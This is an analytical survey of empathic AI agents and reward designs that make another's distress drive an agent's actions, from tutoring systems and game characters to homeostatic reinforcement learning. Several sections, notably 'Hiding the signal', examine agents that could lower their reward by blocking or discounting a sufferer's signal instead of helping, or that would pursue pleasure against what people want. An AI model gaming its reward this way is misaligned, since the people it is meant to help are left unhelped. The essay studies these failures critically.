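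A design like this meets the first three conditions almost by definition. It roughly meets the fourth too, since the program re-estimated the student's state after every turn and could try another action if one failed to raise her morale. It also arguably cares about morale for its own sake, in the thin sense that a program can. Suppose two actions would teach the student equally well but one would leave her happier. If morale has its own term in the utility function, the program picks that one, even though her happiness serves no other objective. If the program valued morale only as a means to learning, it would have no reason to prefer either.

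DT Tutor had nothing recognisable as empathy. It did not react emotionally to the student, so by the definition of Paiva and colleagues it only adapted to her. Morale is also broader than distress. A student can be in low spirits about calculus without suffering much, and raising her morale from good to very good does not relieve any distress.

The evidence that it worked is also limited. *Looking Ahead to Select Tutorial Actions* (2004) evaluated both prototypes on simulated students, because neither was yet part of a complete tutoring system. The evaluation checked whether the program chose sensible actions, like those of human tutors, and chose them quickly enough. Because the students' morale was only a variable in the simulation, the evaluation could not show whether the program was badly wrong about what upsets real students.

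Sucar and Conati worked on another tutor that, like DT Tutor, used a decision network over time, with a utility measure for both learning and affect. They interviewed teachers to find out how they balance the two. In a later controlled study, students learned significantly more when the tutor used its combined model of affect and knowledge, but this doesn't show how much of the gain came from attending to affect. If affect had a value of its own in the utility function, it was natural to measure whether the students felt better.

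### Planning backwards from an emotion

The tutors treated emotion as one quantity among several, but in *I Want to Be Your Friend* (2013), Dias and Paiva made another agent's emotion the explicit goal of a plan. They wanted game characters that deliberately made friends, so they ran appraisal in reverse, starting from the desired emotion and working back to what would cause it.

Dias and Paiva represented the two steps of appraisal, from an event to its desirability and from desirability to an emotion, as planning operators. These had preconditions and effects, like an ordinary action such as opening a door, so the planner could start from an emotion and work back to something that would cause it. In their example, an agent wants another agent, B, to feel joy with an intensity of 3. Under the OCC model, B will feel this after an event that B finds desirable to degree 3. The agent searches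 for such an event, finds that receiving a healing potion qualifies, and adds giving B the potion to its plan.

The agent needed a model of the other agent's mind, so it kept a copy of the appraisal process with that agent's details filled in. It used this copy to simulate how the other agent would react to each possible action. It could therefore treat two agents differently in the same situation, whereas a list of fixed responses could do so only if the designer had thought of both cases.

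If several actions were possible, the planner ranked them by how close their effect would come to the target intensity. Suppose the agent's goal is for B to have a positive emotion of intensity 4, and B would rate a compliment at 2, a potion at 5 and a magic sword at 9. The differences from the target are 2, 1 and 5, so the agent chooses the potion, even though B would rate the sword higher.

Two goals could start this process, and they differ in a way that matters a good deal here.

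| | When it became active | What it aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive goal | the agent liked B more than it thought B liked the agent | a positive emotion in B as intense as the difference in liking |
| Reactive goal | the agent liked B, and B had a negative emotion | a positive emotion in B as intense as the negative one |

The proactive goal was instrumental. The agent tried to please B in order to be liked, as the recruiter found Tom a job in order to earn a commission. Dias and Paiva changed B's liking for the agent by this rule whenever the agent caused an emotion in B:

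new liking = old liking + *k* × *V* × *I*

Here *V* is +1 for a positive emotion and −1 for a negative one, *I* is the emotion's intensity, and *k* is a constant between 0 and 1. If the agent likes B at 6, B likes the agent at 2 and *k* is 0.5, the agent tries to cause a positive emotion of intensity 4. If it succeeds, B's liking rises by 2 and the gap halves, so the agent next aims for an intensity of 2, and then 1. The agent puts in less effort as B comes to like it more, and once they like each other equally, this goal gives it no reason to please B, however B feels.

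The reactive goal became active when someone the agent liked felt bad, and it aimed to make that person feel good. The planner chose actions by their expected effect on that person's emotions. Neither the goal's trigger nor its success condition depended on whether the person liked the agent. Even if the person already liked the agent as much as possible, the agent would still have wanted to help when they got hurt.

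As published, the reactive goal had the target's emotion as its end point, and a stronger friendship was a side effect. Dias and Paiva did introduce both goals as ways to establish or maintain relationships, and they noted that success with the reactive goal would also make the target like the agent more. But that explains where the goal came from, much as evolution explains a parent's desire to protect a child.

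The goal still only approximated wanting the target's relief. An agent could meet it by causing a new positive emotion even if the negative one continued, so a well-chosen compliment could be enough while B was still bleeding. The goal applied only to targets the agent liked. The characters also had other goals, such as fighting enemies and healing themselves, but Dias and Paiva do not explain how much of these an agent would give up to comfort a friend, so the third condition is hard to judge.

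### Friendship with a warrior called Varsuvius

Dias and Paiva tested the model in the role-playing game *Neverwinter Nights 2*. The player and two computer-controlled warriors set out to kill a dragon. One of the warriors, Varsuvius, was very fond of the player's character. He could compliment the player, offer advice, praise something they had done, invite them for drinks, or show that he cared. When the player's character was badly hurt, he could also give them a healing potion.

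Twenty-two people played either this version or one in which the characters could not reason about and influence the emotions of others. Afterwards they filled in a friendship questionnaire about Varsuvius, answering as the character they had played. Players of the full version rated him significantly higher on help, intimacy, emotional security and support for their self-image, four of the six functions of friendship measured. The two groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the friendship or their positive feelings towards him.

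The largest effect was on statements such as "Varsuvius helps me when needed". This is unsurprising, because the full version added behaviours such as giving the player a potion. Dias and Paiva said that the study had not directly validated the model, since people's impressions also depended on choices such as the exact wording of a compliment.

Varsuvius reasoned about the emotions of the player's character, which the program calculated from three drives: energy, physical integrity and affiliation. The player's own feelings might have been different, since a person could greatly enjoy a fight in which their warrior was losing blood. To find out whether Varsuvius relieved any human distress, the researchers would have had to measure the player's own mood. They had also prevented players from starting conversations with him, to keep everyone's experience roughly the same, so a player who was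 tired of compliments could not tell him.

### A sympathetic listener that changed its approach

An agent can look as responsive as Varsuvius without any such goal. Three years later, Salvador and colleagues, including Dias and Paiva, modelled what happens when someone tells a friend about a bad experience. Their paper, *Conveying Social Relations in Virtual Agents Through an Emotion Sharing and Response Model* (2016), describes a scene on a virtual train. John has been fined for buying the wrong ticket. His friend Peter sits down next to him, John tells him about it, and Peter replies with sympathy. Later the ticket inspector walks past, and John is reminded of the fine and brings it up again. This time Peter tells him that there is nothing he can do about it.

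Each time John retold the episode, Peter's empathic emotion weakened, and when it was too weak, the program switched from sympathy to resignation. The designers reasoned that if someone keeps returning to the same episode, sympathy has not helped him recover and a different response is needed. But the program implemented this as a fixed rule, so Peter would have switched even if John had found the sympathy very comforting and wanted more.

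Either kind of support made John feel better and like Peter more, but only the second reduced the emotional weight of the fine in his memory. Peter gave this more lasting help only after he had stopped being moved. An agent that wanted to relieve John and could predict these effects might have given the second kind of support the first time.

Salvador and colleagues showed 60 people a video of the scene either with or without the emotional conversation. Those who saw the conversation thought John was more attached to Peter, but not that Peter was more attached to John, although Peter was the one offering support. Salvador and colleagues suggest that viewers would have needed to see an unsupportive Peter for comparison.

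### Coping that changed the agent's own goals

These systems all left the agent's goals unchanged, even if some of those goals concerned another's feelings. In EMA, which Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch developed in the 2000s, an emotion could change the agent's goals. EMA is named after *Emotion and Adaptation*, a book by the psychologist Richard Lazarus, who held that people appraise events and then cope with the resulting emotions.

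An EMA agent kept a record of its beliefs, plans and intentions, including how likely various outcomes were and how much it valued them. It appraised events against this record. A threat to a goal it valued, for instance, produced something like fear, which triggered coping. The agent could cope by making or carrying out a plan to deal with the problem. It could also change the record by giving up an intention, deciding that the threatened goal mattered less, judging a good outcome more likely, or blaming someone else.

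EMA shows that designers in the 2000s knew how to connect an emotion to an agent's goals and intentions, and that some had done it. But these emotions were the agent's own reactions to what happened to things it valued. Another person's suffering would trigger coping only if the designer had already made the agent value that person's welfare, and the motive would then come from that value.

Coping also creates a problem for anyone who hopes that feeling bad about another's distress will lead an agent to help. Suppose Ruth's care robot, which gives her distress a weight of 1, copes in this way. It could relieve its bad feeling by fetching her medicine, but it could also lower the weight to 0, after which her crying would no longer bother it and it could go on vacuuming. Because the robot could escape the feeling without leaving the room, a researcher who ran the escape test on it would have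 to keep the weight fixed as well as lock the room, or check afterwards whether the weight had changed.

An EMA agent can cope with a negative emotion by playing down the problem that caused it, much as people do when they decide that a victim's troubles are not so serious. This makes EMA a realistic model of human emotion but also an unreliable basis for help. Whether the agent helps depends as much on the kind of coping it chooses as on the emotion that triggers it.

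### A proposal based on needs

Besides a simple blend of emotional parameters and a method based on the OCC model, Enz and colleagues sketched a third approach that starts from motivation instead of adding it at the end. It is based on PSI, a general theory of the mind by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner. A PSI agent has five basic needs. Its possible intentions compete, and the strength of each depends on how urgent the need behind it is and how likely the agent is to satisfy that need, judging by past experience.

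PSI treats an emotion as a way of processing information rather than as a separate label with an intensity. When a PSI agent has a strong need for certainty and competence, for example, it becomes highly aroused, perceives and plans less precisely, and is easily distracted by its surroundings. The theory calls this combination of changes fear. The changes help the agent react quickly and notice further dangers.

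To produce affective empathy, the agent would perceive these settings in another agent and shift its own towards them from its current state. It would learn from experience what others feel. Another agent's fear would change how it perceived, planned and chose between intentions, a much deeper effect than displaying a frightened face.

But the intentions would still serve the agent's own needs. If Tom is frightened about money and a PSI version of Nadia takes on his settings, she becomes jumpy, careless and easily distracted, and she may look harder for threats to herself. As Enz and colleagues describe it, the proposal gives her no need that Tom's being all right would satisfy, so the fear she copies from him has no particular connection to him. It may even make her worse at helping, since finding Tom a job takes concentration.

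Enz and colleagues tested the three approaches on paper, without implementing the model. They used a German newspaper magazine's column in which an expert, Rainer Erlinger, answered readers' moral questions. One reader had been angry throughout a film because a stranger sat right beside her in a nearly empty cinema. Another had accepted expensive salon vouchers from an unfaithful ex-boyfriend and could no longer enjoy her haircut. Two psychologists rewrote Erlinger's answers to four such questions according to each model.

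Twenty-six people then imagined that they were editors hiring an expert for the column and rated the answers using a list of adjectives that measures empathy. Each person saw one answer to each question. The question had a large effect on the ratings (F = 43.24, p < 0.001), and the cinema answers were rated least empathic whichever model was used. The model had no significant main effect. In individual comparisons, the simple if-then approach scored higher than the OCC version and Erlinger's originals, though Enz and colleagues did not treat this as a firm result. Neither group had rated every model on the same question, so differences between questions could be mistaken for differences between models.

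Even a clearer result would only have shown the effect of wording. The psychologists changed only phrases about thoughts, feelings and wishes, and kept the rest of each answer identical. This made the comparison fairer, but it also meant that every model had to give nearly the same advice. An expert who badly wanted the reader to feel better might have suggested something different. Motivation could therefore hardly make a difference in the test, even for the theory with the most to offer on it.

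### How close they came

The table applies the four conditions to each design, and separates Dias and Paiva's two goals because they give different results.

| Design | Target's state in the aim | Chosen by expected effect | Could outweigh other aims | Kept trying until relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | no, it only triggered help | no | took effort, but did not weigh it | helped again while pleasure stayed low |
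| iCat, adaptive version | yes, as a reward | yes, from experience | no rival aim in the reward | one attempt per turn |
| DT Tutor | yes, as morale | yes | yes | reconsidered every turn |
| Dias and Paiva, proactive goal | yes, as a means to being liked | yes | not described | stopped once liking was mutual |
| Dias and Paiva, reactive goal | yes | yes | not described | until the target felt something positive |
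| Peter on the train | no | no | no | changed his reply by rule |
| EMA | only if the designer gave the agent a stake | yes, when it planned | yes | could cope by giving up the goal |
| PSI proposal | no | not for the target | no | no |

The claim that empathic agents only selected outputs is therefore too strong. The adaptive iCat, DT Tutor, and Dias and Paiva's characters all chose actions by their effect on another's emotional state, with the aim of improving it. They were doing this by 2013, with planners and decision networks that other researchers could also have used.

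Whether any of these systems pursued relief for its own sake depends on how strictly one defines that phrase. Dias and Paiva's reactive goal is the strongest candidate, because nothing in its definition made the target's feelings a means to something else. DT Tutor is the next strongest, if its morale term had a value independent of learning. Neither design had been shown to relieve a real person's distress. Dias and Paiva's goal worked on the calculated emotions of a game character, and DT Tutor's evaluation used simulated students.

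The agents with the most elaborate empathic emotions were not the ones that came closest to empathy as motivation. MAX computed a finely graded emotion about his partner and used it to set a distance and a speed, while Peter used his emotion to choose between two kinds of remark. DT Tutor had no emotion about the student. Dias and Paiva's characters had emotions of their own, but their reactive goal to help did not depend on them. That goal became active when the target felt bad and the agent liked the target, so the agent would have set out to help even if it felt nothing about the target's trouble.

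## Building another's distress into an agent's own drive

Dias and Paiva gave their characters a goal of comforting friends and a planner to pursue it. A more direct way to make another's distress motivate an agent is to add it to a number the agent already acts to reduce. An agent that eats to reduce its own hunger then has the same kind of reason to feed a hungry neighbour. Yoshida and Man (2024) built agents of this kind in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. Their work is more recent than most of the work described so far, but it used small neural networks and no language model.

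### Reward for reducing a drive

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It gradually changes its policy, the way it chooses actions, to maximize its total reward over time. Later rewards usually count slightly less than earlier ones. The designer decides what to reward, which strongly influences what the program learns to pursue.

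Homeostatic reinforcement learning takes its reward from the way living bodies regulate themselves. A body keeps its temperature and blood sugar close to target levels, or set points. The drive *D* is a number that measures how far an agent's internal state is from its set point, and the reward is

reward = β × (*D* now − *D* next)

where β is a positive constant that only sets the scale. If a robot's low battery gives it a drive of 5 and charging brings this down to 2, the reward is 3β. If the drive goes back up to 5, the reward is −3β.

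This formula has an odd feature, which is that an agent with a constant drive of 5 gets the same reward at each step as one with a constant drive of 0, namely nothing. The difference appears in the total. If each reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is slightly less than 1, the rewards add up to

β × [*D*₀ − (1 − γ) × (*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)]

The agent can't change its starting drive, *D*₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping its drive as low as possible from then on.

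Yoshida and Man's addition was to let one agent's drive include another's:

D = D_possessor + w × D_partner

The coupling weight, *w*, has the same role as the weight Ruth's care robot gave to her distress. Yoshida and Man set it to 0.5, so the partner's need counted half as much as the agent's own.

### The food-sharing experiment

The simplest experiment was based on the primatologist Frans de Waal's observation that brown capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh will share food when only one of them can reach it. In the simulation, one agent, the Possessor, had food, while the other, the Partner, had none and could not act.

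Each agent's energy was either High or Low. At each step, an agent with High energy had a 0.1 chance of dropping to Low, where it stayed until it got food. The Possessor could EAT, which set its own energy to High, or PASS, which set the Partner's energy to High. If either agent stayed Low for ten steps, the episode ended.

In the main text of their 2024 paper, Yoshida and Man describe PASS as restoring the Possessor's energy. This must be a misprint, because PASS feeds the Partner in both the appendix and their 2025 paper.

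They compared four conditions, with 20 runs of each, and measured how long both agents survived, up to 2,000 steps.

| Condition | Possessor observed the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counted in the Possessor's | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | yes | no | much the same |
| Affective | no | yes | passed food often, whether or not the Partner was hungry |
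| Full | yes | yes | passed food mainly when the Partner was hungry |

Both agents survived for long periods only in the affective and full conditions. Observing the Partner's hunger did not help on its own, but it made a coupled Possessor more selective.

### The rewards for eating and passing

A one-step calculation explains most of these results. Yoshida and Man set the drive to about 0.05 for High energy and 3.0 for Low. The table below simplifies these to 0 and 1, sets β to 1, and gives the average reward for a single step. An agent that gets food ends the step with High energy, and an agent with High energy that gets no food has the usual 0.1 chance of dropping to Low.

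| Possessor | Partner | EAT, *w* = 0 | PASS, *w* = 0 | EAT, *w* = 0.5 | PASS, *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.1 |
| High | Low | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Low | High | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Low | Low | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row with coupling, the Partner's hunger gives the Possessor a drive of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Passing food removes that drive, but the Possessor goes without a meal and has a 0.1 chance of becoming hungry, so the average reward is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. With the real drive values, every number in the table would be about 2.9 times as large, and the better action in each row would be the same.

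Without coupling, eating is better in every row, even when the Possessor is full. With coupling, passing is better when the Possessor is full and the Partner is hungry, and eating is better in the other three rows. This matches what the Possessor learned in the full condition. When both are hungry, the coupled Possessor eats first because its own hunger counts double. It would feed the Partner first only if *w* were above 1.

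In the affective condition, the Possessor couldn't see whether the Partner was hungry. A full Possessor that looks one step ahead does better by passing food than by eating it whenever the chance that the Partner is hungry is above one in nine, or about 11%. A Partner that has just eaten has a 19% chance of being hungry after two steps without food, so frequent passing makes sense. Yoshida and Man also read the behaviour as a strategy of oversupply.

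### Agents that could move

Yoshida and Man then tried two larger worlds. The first was a row of five positions, with food at the right-hand end and the Partner stuck at the left. To feed the Partner, the Possessor had to fetch the food, carry it across and hand it over, but it could eat the food at any point on the way. Energy was now continuous, with a set point of 0. It fell by 0.003 per step and rose by 0.1 with each meal, and the drive was the square of the energy level.

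Squaring makes a large shortage count for much more than a small one. Suppose the Possessor is carrying food, its own energy is −0.1 and the Partner's is −0.5. Eating would reduce the Possessor's own drive from 0.01 to 0. Passing the food would reduce the Partner's drive from 0.25 to 0.16, and half of that reduction, 0.045, counts for the Possessor. This is more than the 0.01 it would gain by eating, so it does better to pass the food, even though its own energy has more weight than the Partner's. Squaring also makes overfeeding harmful, since energy 0.1 above the set point produces the same drive as energy 0.1 below it. In the affective condition, the Possessor fed the Partner at widely varying energy levels, and the Partner's drive varied considerably as a result.

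In the second world, both agents could move around a field, gather food and share it. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could no longer move. At each step, either agent had a 0.0005 chance of an accident that immediately reduced its energy to −0.7. The injured agent then lost 0.001 energy per step, so the other had about 300 steps to bring it food before its energy reached −1 and the episode ended. In one sequence from the affective condition, an agent collected a food pellet and brought it to its immobile partner, which could then move again.

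The pattern from the first experiment held in both worlds. Agents without coupling did not learn to help, even when they could observe the other's energy.

### Reading need from a display

In all these experiments, the simulation gave the Possessor the Partner's true energy, either as an observation or as part of its drive. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, removed this direct access. Each agent instead had an outward display of five numbers, which a fixed neural network calculated from its energy. Both agents had the same network, on the assumption that animals of one species express their states in similar ways.

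The Possessor learned to reverse this calculation. It had access to both its own energy and its own display, so it could train a second network, the decoder, to estimate energy from display. It then applied the decoder to the Partner's display and used the estimate in place of the Partner's true energy in its coupled drive.

This worked in both the food-sharing world and the row of five positions. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in the row, with 95% confidence intervals from 20 runs. For comparison, Yoshida and Man also ran each condition with a decoder left in its random initial state.

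| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, observing the display itself | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, observing the decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, observing the display itself | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, observing the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats takes 333 steps to starve. The averages in the cognitive condition are close to 333, which suggests that a Possessor with accurate information about the Partner's hunger gave it almost nothing.

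The right-hand column gives the results for an untrained decoder, which turns the display into a more or less arbitrary number. The Partner still lived three to five times as long as in the cognitive condition. Yoshida and Man had not expected this and left it for further work. In some runs, the number may have happened to fall when the Partner ate, so the Possessor learned to feed it. The very wide intervals would fit this explanation. If so, the Possessor was trying to lower whatever number the decoder produced, and it helped the Partner to the extent that the number was connected to the Partner's hunger.

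### How much follows from the reward

A sceptic could say that the main result was predictable, because an agent learns to do what its designer rewards. The designers rewarded two of the four Possessors for the Partner's energy. The other two got nothing for sharing and gave up a meal each time.

This is largely right. The table of rewards is enough to predict that the "none" and "cognitive" conditions would fail, without any simulation. Yoshida and Man acknowledged this by including an analysis showing that eating was always best for the Possessor alone. For these two conditions, the 20 runs mostly confirm that the learning algorithm found the best policy.

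The set-up also removed a selfish reason to help. The Possessor got reward only for reducing its own drive, so once it was full it had nothing more to gain, and it lost nothing when the Partner's starvation ended the episode for both agents. If Yoshida and Man had instead rewarded the Possessor for each step it survived, it would have had a good reason to feed the Partner, and it could have used the Partner's observed energy to decide when. Their conclusion that agents need some motivation beyond their own homeostasis to help is therefore too general, because it holds only in worlds where helping doesn't benefit the helper.

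It is not surprising that the agents in the open field failed to learn reciprocity. Each would eventually need rescuing, but an agent waits 2,000 steps on average for its next accident. At the discount rate Yoshida and Man used, a favour returned after that long counts for about 5% of what it would count for immediately, and the other agent would also have to learn to return it.

Still, the cognitive condition bears on a current disagreement about whether empathy needs its own term in an agent's reward. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* hypothesizes that empathy could come from the agent's learned model of its own reward, with no extra term for anyone else. An agent that has learned that hunger is bad might mistakenly apply the lesson to another's hunger. Steven Byrnes, who studies how human social motives might work in brain-like AI, argues in *Social drives 1* (2025)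 that the mistake wouldn't last, because a learner drops any desire that stops predicting reward. The Possessor's failure to share fits his view, but it is weak evidence because the Partner's energy arrived as a separate input, which made it easy for the network to learn that this number had no bearing on its reward.

The more useful findings concern what coupling and information each add when the other is already present. Yoshida and Man changed one term in the reward and kept the learning algorithm and available actions the same, so the contrast is unusually clean. Many of the older empathic agents resembled the cognitive condition, because they estimated someone's state but had no drive that depended on it.

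It is harder to say whether a trained Possessor has a motive. During training, the Partner's hunger affected which actions the algorithm reinforced. After training, the Possessor in the affective condition had only its own energy as an input, so it didn't respond to the Partner. It passed food much as Rule-fetcher brought Ruth her bottle. The Possessor in the full condition did respond to the Partner's hunger, but it may have learned only "if the Partner is Low, pass". To find out, a researcher could stop the passed food from having any effect and fix the policy so that it can't learn further. A Possessor that kept passing useless food would be following a habit. Yoshida and Man describe no such test. If learning continued, the Possessor would eventually stop passing the useless food, so it makes more sense to attribute the motive to the policy and learning algorithm together than to the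 finished policy alone.

### Hiding the signal

An agent with a coupled drive can reduce the part that comes from its partner either by relieving the partner's need or by stopping the need from registering. Such a drive is the software version of personal distress. Yoshida and Man begin both papers by describing the distress and the pull to help that people feel when they see suffering. Batson's escape experiments suggest that people moved mainly by personal distress tend to leave when leaving is easy.

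The two papers use different inputs for the coupled drive. The original version used the Partner's true energy, so the Possessor could reduce that part of the drive only by feeding the Partner. This version is like the Ruth's robot that minimises her distress. The display version used an estimate, which an agent can lower without changing the quantity being estimated.

Suppose the Possessor has a third action, HIDE, which permanently blocks the Partner's display, and the program treats a missing display as no need. The Possessor is full and the Partner is hungry, as in the second row of the table of rewards. Hiding removes the 0.5 that came from the Partner's hunger but makes the Possessor miss one meal, so its average reward is 0.4, the same as for passing. Over more than one step, hiding earns more than passing, because a Possessor that passes will have to give up more meals when the Partner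 gets hungry again, while one that hides can eat at every step for the rest of the episode.

Yoshida and Man did not test this. In their experiments, the Possessor had no way to hide or avoid the display, which reached it wherever it was. They also trained the decoder only to reconstruct the Possessor's own energy. If they had trained it to increase reward, it might have learned to read every display as contentment. These choices suited an experiment on whether agents could learn to read each other, but the results can't show whether the Possessor would have chosen to help if it could have looked away.

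Byrnes thinks people face the same temptation. His "Sympathy Reward" makes it unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering, which gives a person a motive to help but also a motive to look away. People can also avoid the unpleasant feeling by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, is unimportant or is really doing fine. Byrnes finds it puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that people do so partly because they enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate, and partly because anxiety drags their attention back to the problem.

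He also describes a partial remedy. Someone who sees a spider stays uneasy after closing their eyes, because believing that a spider is nearby is unpleasant, as well as seeing it. A designer could similarly tie a robot's drive to its best estimate of how Ruth is doing, and have the estimate persist when she is out of sight. The robot would then gain nothing by going into the next room, though it might still gain by persuading itself that she had calmed down.

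### Imagining oneself in the other's place

An agent can also give weight to another's situation without reading any display of emotion. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) presents a method meant to keep learning agents from harming bystanders while pursuing a task. The agent imagines swapping places with the other and estimates how good its situation would then be.

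It extends Q-learning, in which a program learns the long-run reward it can expect from each action in each situation. Their agent learned this in the ordinary way for itself. It also learned a second set of values, which it used to choose its actions:

combined value = *s* × own value + (1 − *s*) × value of being in the other's place

Here *s* is selfishness, which ranges from 0, where the agent considers only the other agent, to 1, where it is an ordinary Q-learner. To compute the last term, the program constructed a version of the world with the two agents' positions swapped and used the agent's own value estimates to look up how much reward it would expect there.

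For example, suppose a robot can drive straight past a cat or go round it. By its own values, driving past is worth 20 and going round is worth 18. It would expect 4 if it were the cat in the first case and 19 in the second. A robot with a selfishness of 1 drives past. At 0.5, driving past is worth 12 and going round is worth 18.5, so it goes round. (These values are invented.)

In the first experiment, a robot shared a room with a cat that moved at random. The robot got a reward of 1 for each step it stayed in operation, up to 500. When the two collided, the one that had been above or to the right harmed the other. The episode ended if the robot was harmed, while a harmed cat left the room. Since the cat was the only danger, a selfish robot had a reason to get rid of it. The more selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived more easily. The less selfish ones took longer to learn,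 but eventually survived without harming it.

In the second experiment, a robot and a randomly moving human collected nine batteries. For each of them, the first battery collected was worth 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.8, and so on. The nine batteries would be worth 5.4 in total if one of them took them all, but 7.4 if they split them five and four. Robots with lower selfishness left more batteries for the human. The division was most equal at a selfishness of 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot ended up with less than the human. Bussmann and colleagues averaged both sets of results over only five runs and called them a proof of concept.

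The agent avoids one problem with displays, because the robot can take account of a cat that doesn't look frightened. But the programmers wrote the swap by hand, and the program carried it out even when the cat was outside the robot's field of view. A robot with ordinary sensors would have to notice the cat first, and it might do better by its own measure if it failed to notice the cat.

The method also assumes that the agent and the other are rewarded by the same things. As Bussmann and colleagues point out, a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat won't. They suggested adding a signal that lets the other report when something bad has happened to it, or learning the other's rewards from its behaviour. *EMOTE* (2023) describes a later design that learns to translate the other's situation into the agent's own terms. It learned to treat the other agent's pellets as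 equivalent to the learner's. In one environment, however, it sometimes treated a button as valuable to the other agent, apparently because the button was in front of a door the other agent was heading for.

This agent knows less about the other than Yoshida and Man's Possessor does, so it has to guess more. Both designs make the other's situation part of what the agent tries to improve. Bussmann and colleagues separated estimating the other's situation, which they called "empathy", from deciding how much it should count, which they called "ethics".

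### The case for vulnerable machines

Man was also one of ten co-authors, with the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, of a more ambitious paper. *Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023) argued for machines with something like feelings of their own, based on a body or internal state that can be harmed. Balkenius and Canamero had earlier proposed grounding a robot's morality in bodily regulation and learning rather than in rules imposed from outside.

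The argument compares a machine that only predicts emotions and performs sympathy to human sociopaths, who can often tell what others feel and respond suitably but harm them anyway. Designers cannot make up for this with rules, because a machine flexible enough to be useful will meet situations they did not foresee. Damasio concludes, as Margaret Crable reports in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, that an empathic machine must plan and behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". To do that, it must first be something that can be harmed. In 2019, Damasio and Man had proposed building robots that can sense danger to their own existence and that act to keep internal variables for their health in balance.

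The first half of this argument is strong. The cognitive condition illustrates it on a small scale, since the Possessor knew exactly how hungry the Partner was and let it starve. Understanding pain would not by itself give a robot a reason to relieve it, which is also an objection to what a few respondents wanted in the survey *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, namely robots that understand pain without feeling any.

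But even if the other's harm must matter to the machine, it doesn't follow that the machine must be vulnerable. A designer could delete the Possessor's own drive and leave only *w* × D_partner. In the food-sharing world, passing would then be the better action in every row of the table. The Possessor would go hungry, so a sensible designer would want it to eat enough to keep helping, but it could value its own energy only as a means of helping. In Yoshida and Man's experiments, the coupling term produced the help, and the Possessor's own hunger competed with it. Yoshida and Man did not compare vulnerable helpers with invulnerable ones.

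Vulnerability may be more useful for understanding others than for caring about them. The Possessor learned to read the Partner's display from how its own display changed with its hunger, and Bussmann's robot learned that collisions were bad by suffering the worse outcome in some of them. A machine with no needs would have to learn about need in some other way, such as from people's reports. That seems possible, but the agents in these experiments received no such reports.

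A machine with needs of its own has interests that can conflict with other people's. SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) raises the worry that a survival drive would create dangers that machines don't otherwise pose, and reports Man and Damasio's answer, which was to give the machine empathy as well. How reassuring this is depends on the size and sign of the weight *w*. At 0.5, the Possessor feeds itself first whenever both are hungry. Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) describes how Dieter Vanderelst made a helpful robot competitive or aggressive with a very simple change to its logic. In a coupled drive, the equivalent change is a minus sign in front of *w*. If such a machine could suffer, it might also be wrong to build it. According to *Artificial consciousness*, a review of the field, the philosopher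 Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on work towards conscious machines until 2050 for this reason.

Even a securely positive weight might not produce the kind of help people want. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues that a powerful agent with only Sympathy Reward would try to maximise people's pleasure regardless of what they wanted, for instance by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. The sedative that Ruth's robot might consider is a milder case of the same problem. Byrnes thinks a separate motive restrains people, the wish for others' approval, which develops into pride in being honest and respecting what others want. The coupling equation has no term for that motive. A Partner with one need and two possible states could not reveal the gap, because feeding it was both what it needed and the only thing the Possessor could do for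 it.

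## Why designers rarely took the step

Designers can build a coupled drive by adding one term to an agent's reward, and Dias and Paiva had shown by 2013 that a planner could take someone else's relief as its goal. Few designers of empathic agents used these techniques, even though they were available.

### How rare it was

Paiva and colleagues summarise their 2017 survey in two tables, one covering nine virtual agents and the other five robots. For each system, they list how the empathic emotion arises, what modulates it and what results from it. They call these results "empathic outcomes" in the text, but in both tables the column is headed "Empathy Expression", and every entry in it is a way of displaying something.

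| What the agent produced | Virtual agents | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Language only | 1 | 0 |
| Facial expression only | 1 | 1 |
| Several channels, such as face and words | 6 | 3 |
| Copying the user, in one case with reflective listening | 1 | 1 |

None of the survey's entries mentions an agent doing anything about a person's problem, even though the survey requires agents to be able to act in ways that may change the other's state.

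The tables undercount help, though. The row for Boukricha's model includes the form of role-taking that MAX used in the tower-building game but lists only emotional expression as the result, although according to the survey's text, MAX's empathy affected how he helped. The iCat's supportive behaviours are missing too. Researchers who had worked on both systems wrote the survey, so they must have left the help out because of how they defined the column. If these two systems are counted as helping, twelve of the fourteen only produced displays, or eleven if the "situation-appropriate action" in Rodrigues's model was a form of help.

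Fourteen systems also can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole field, because Paiva and colleagues chose work they considered seminal, and under their definition DT Tutor was adaptive rather than empathic. A count that started from tutoring programs would probably have included more agents that acted on a student's state. But the tables are a fair guide to what builders of empathic agents thought they were building. Of the fourteen, only the adaptive version of the iCat is known to have chosen its help based on the effect on the user.

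### What researchers wanted to find out

Perhaps most researchers wanted to know how people respond to a machine that seems to care. If so, we would expect them to vary the agent's displays, keep its other behaviour the same, and measure what people thought of it. Three well-known experiments mostly fit this description.

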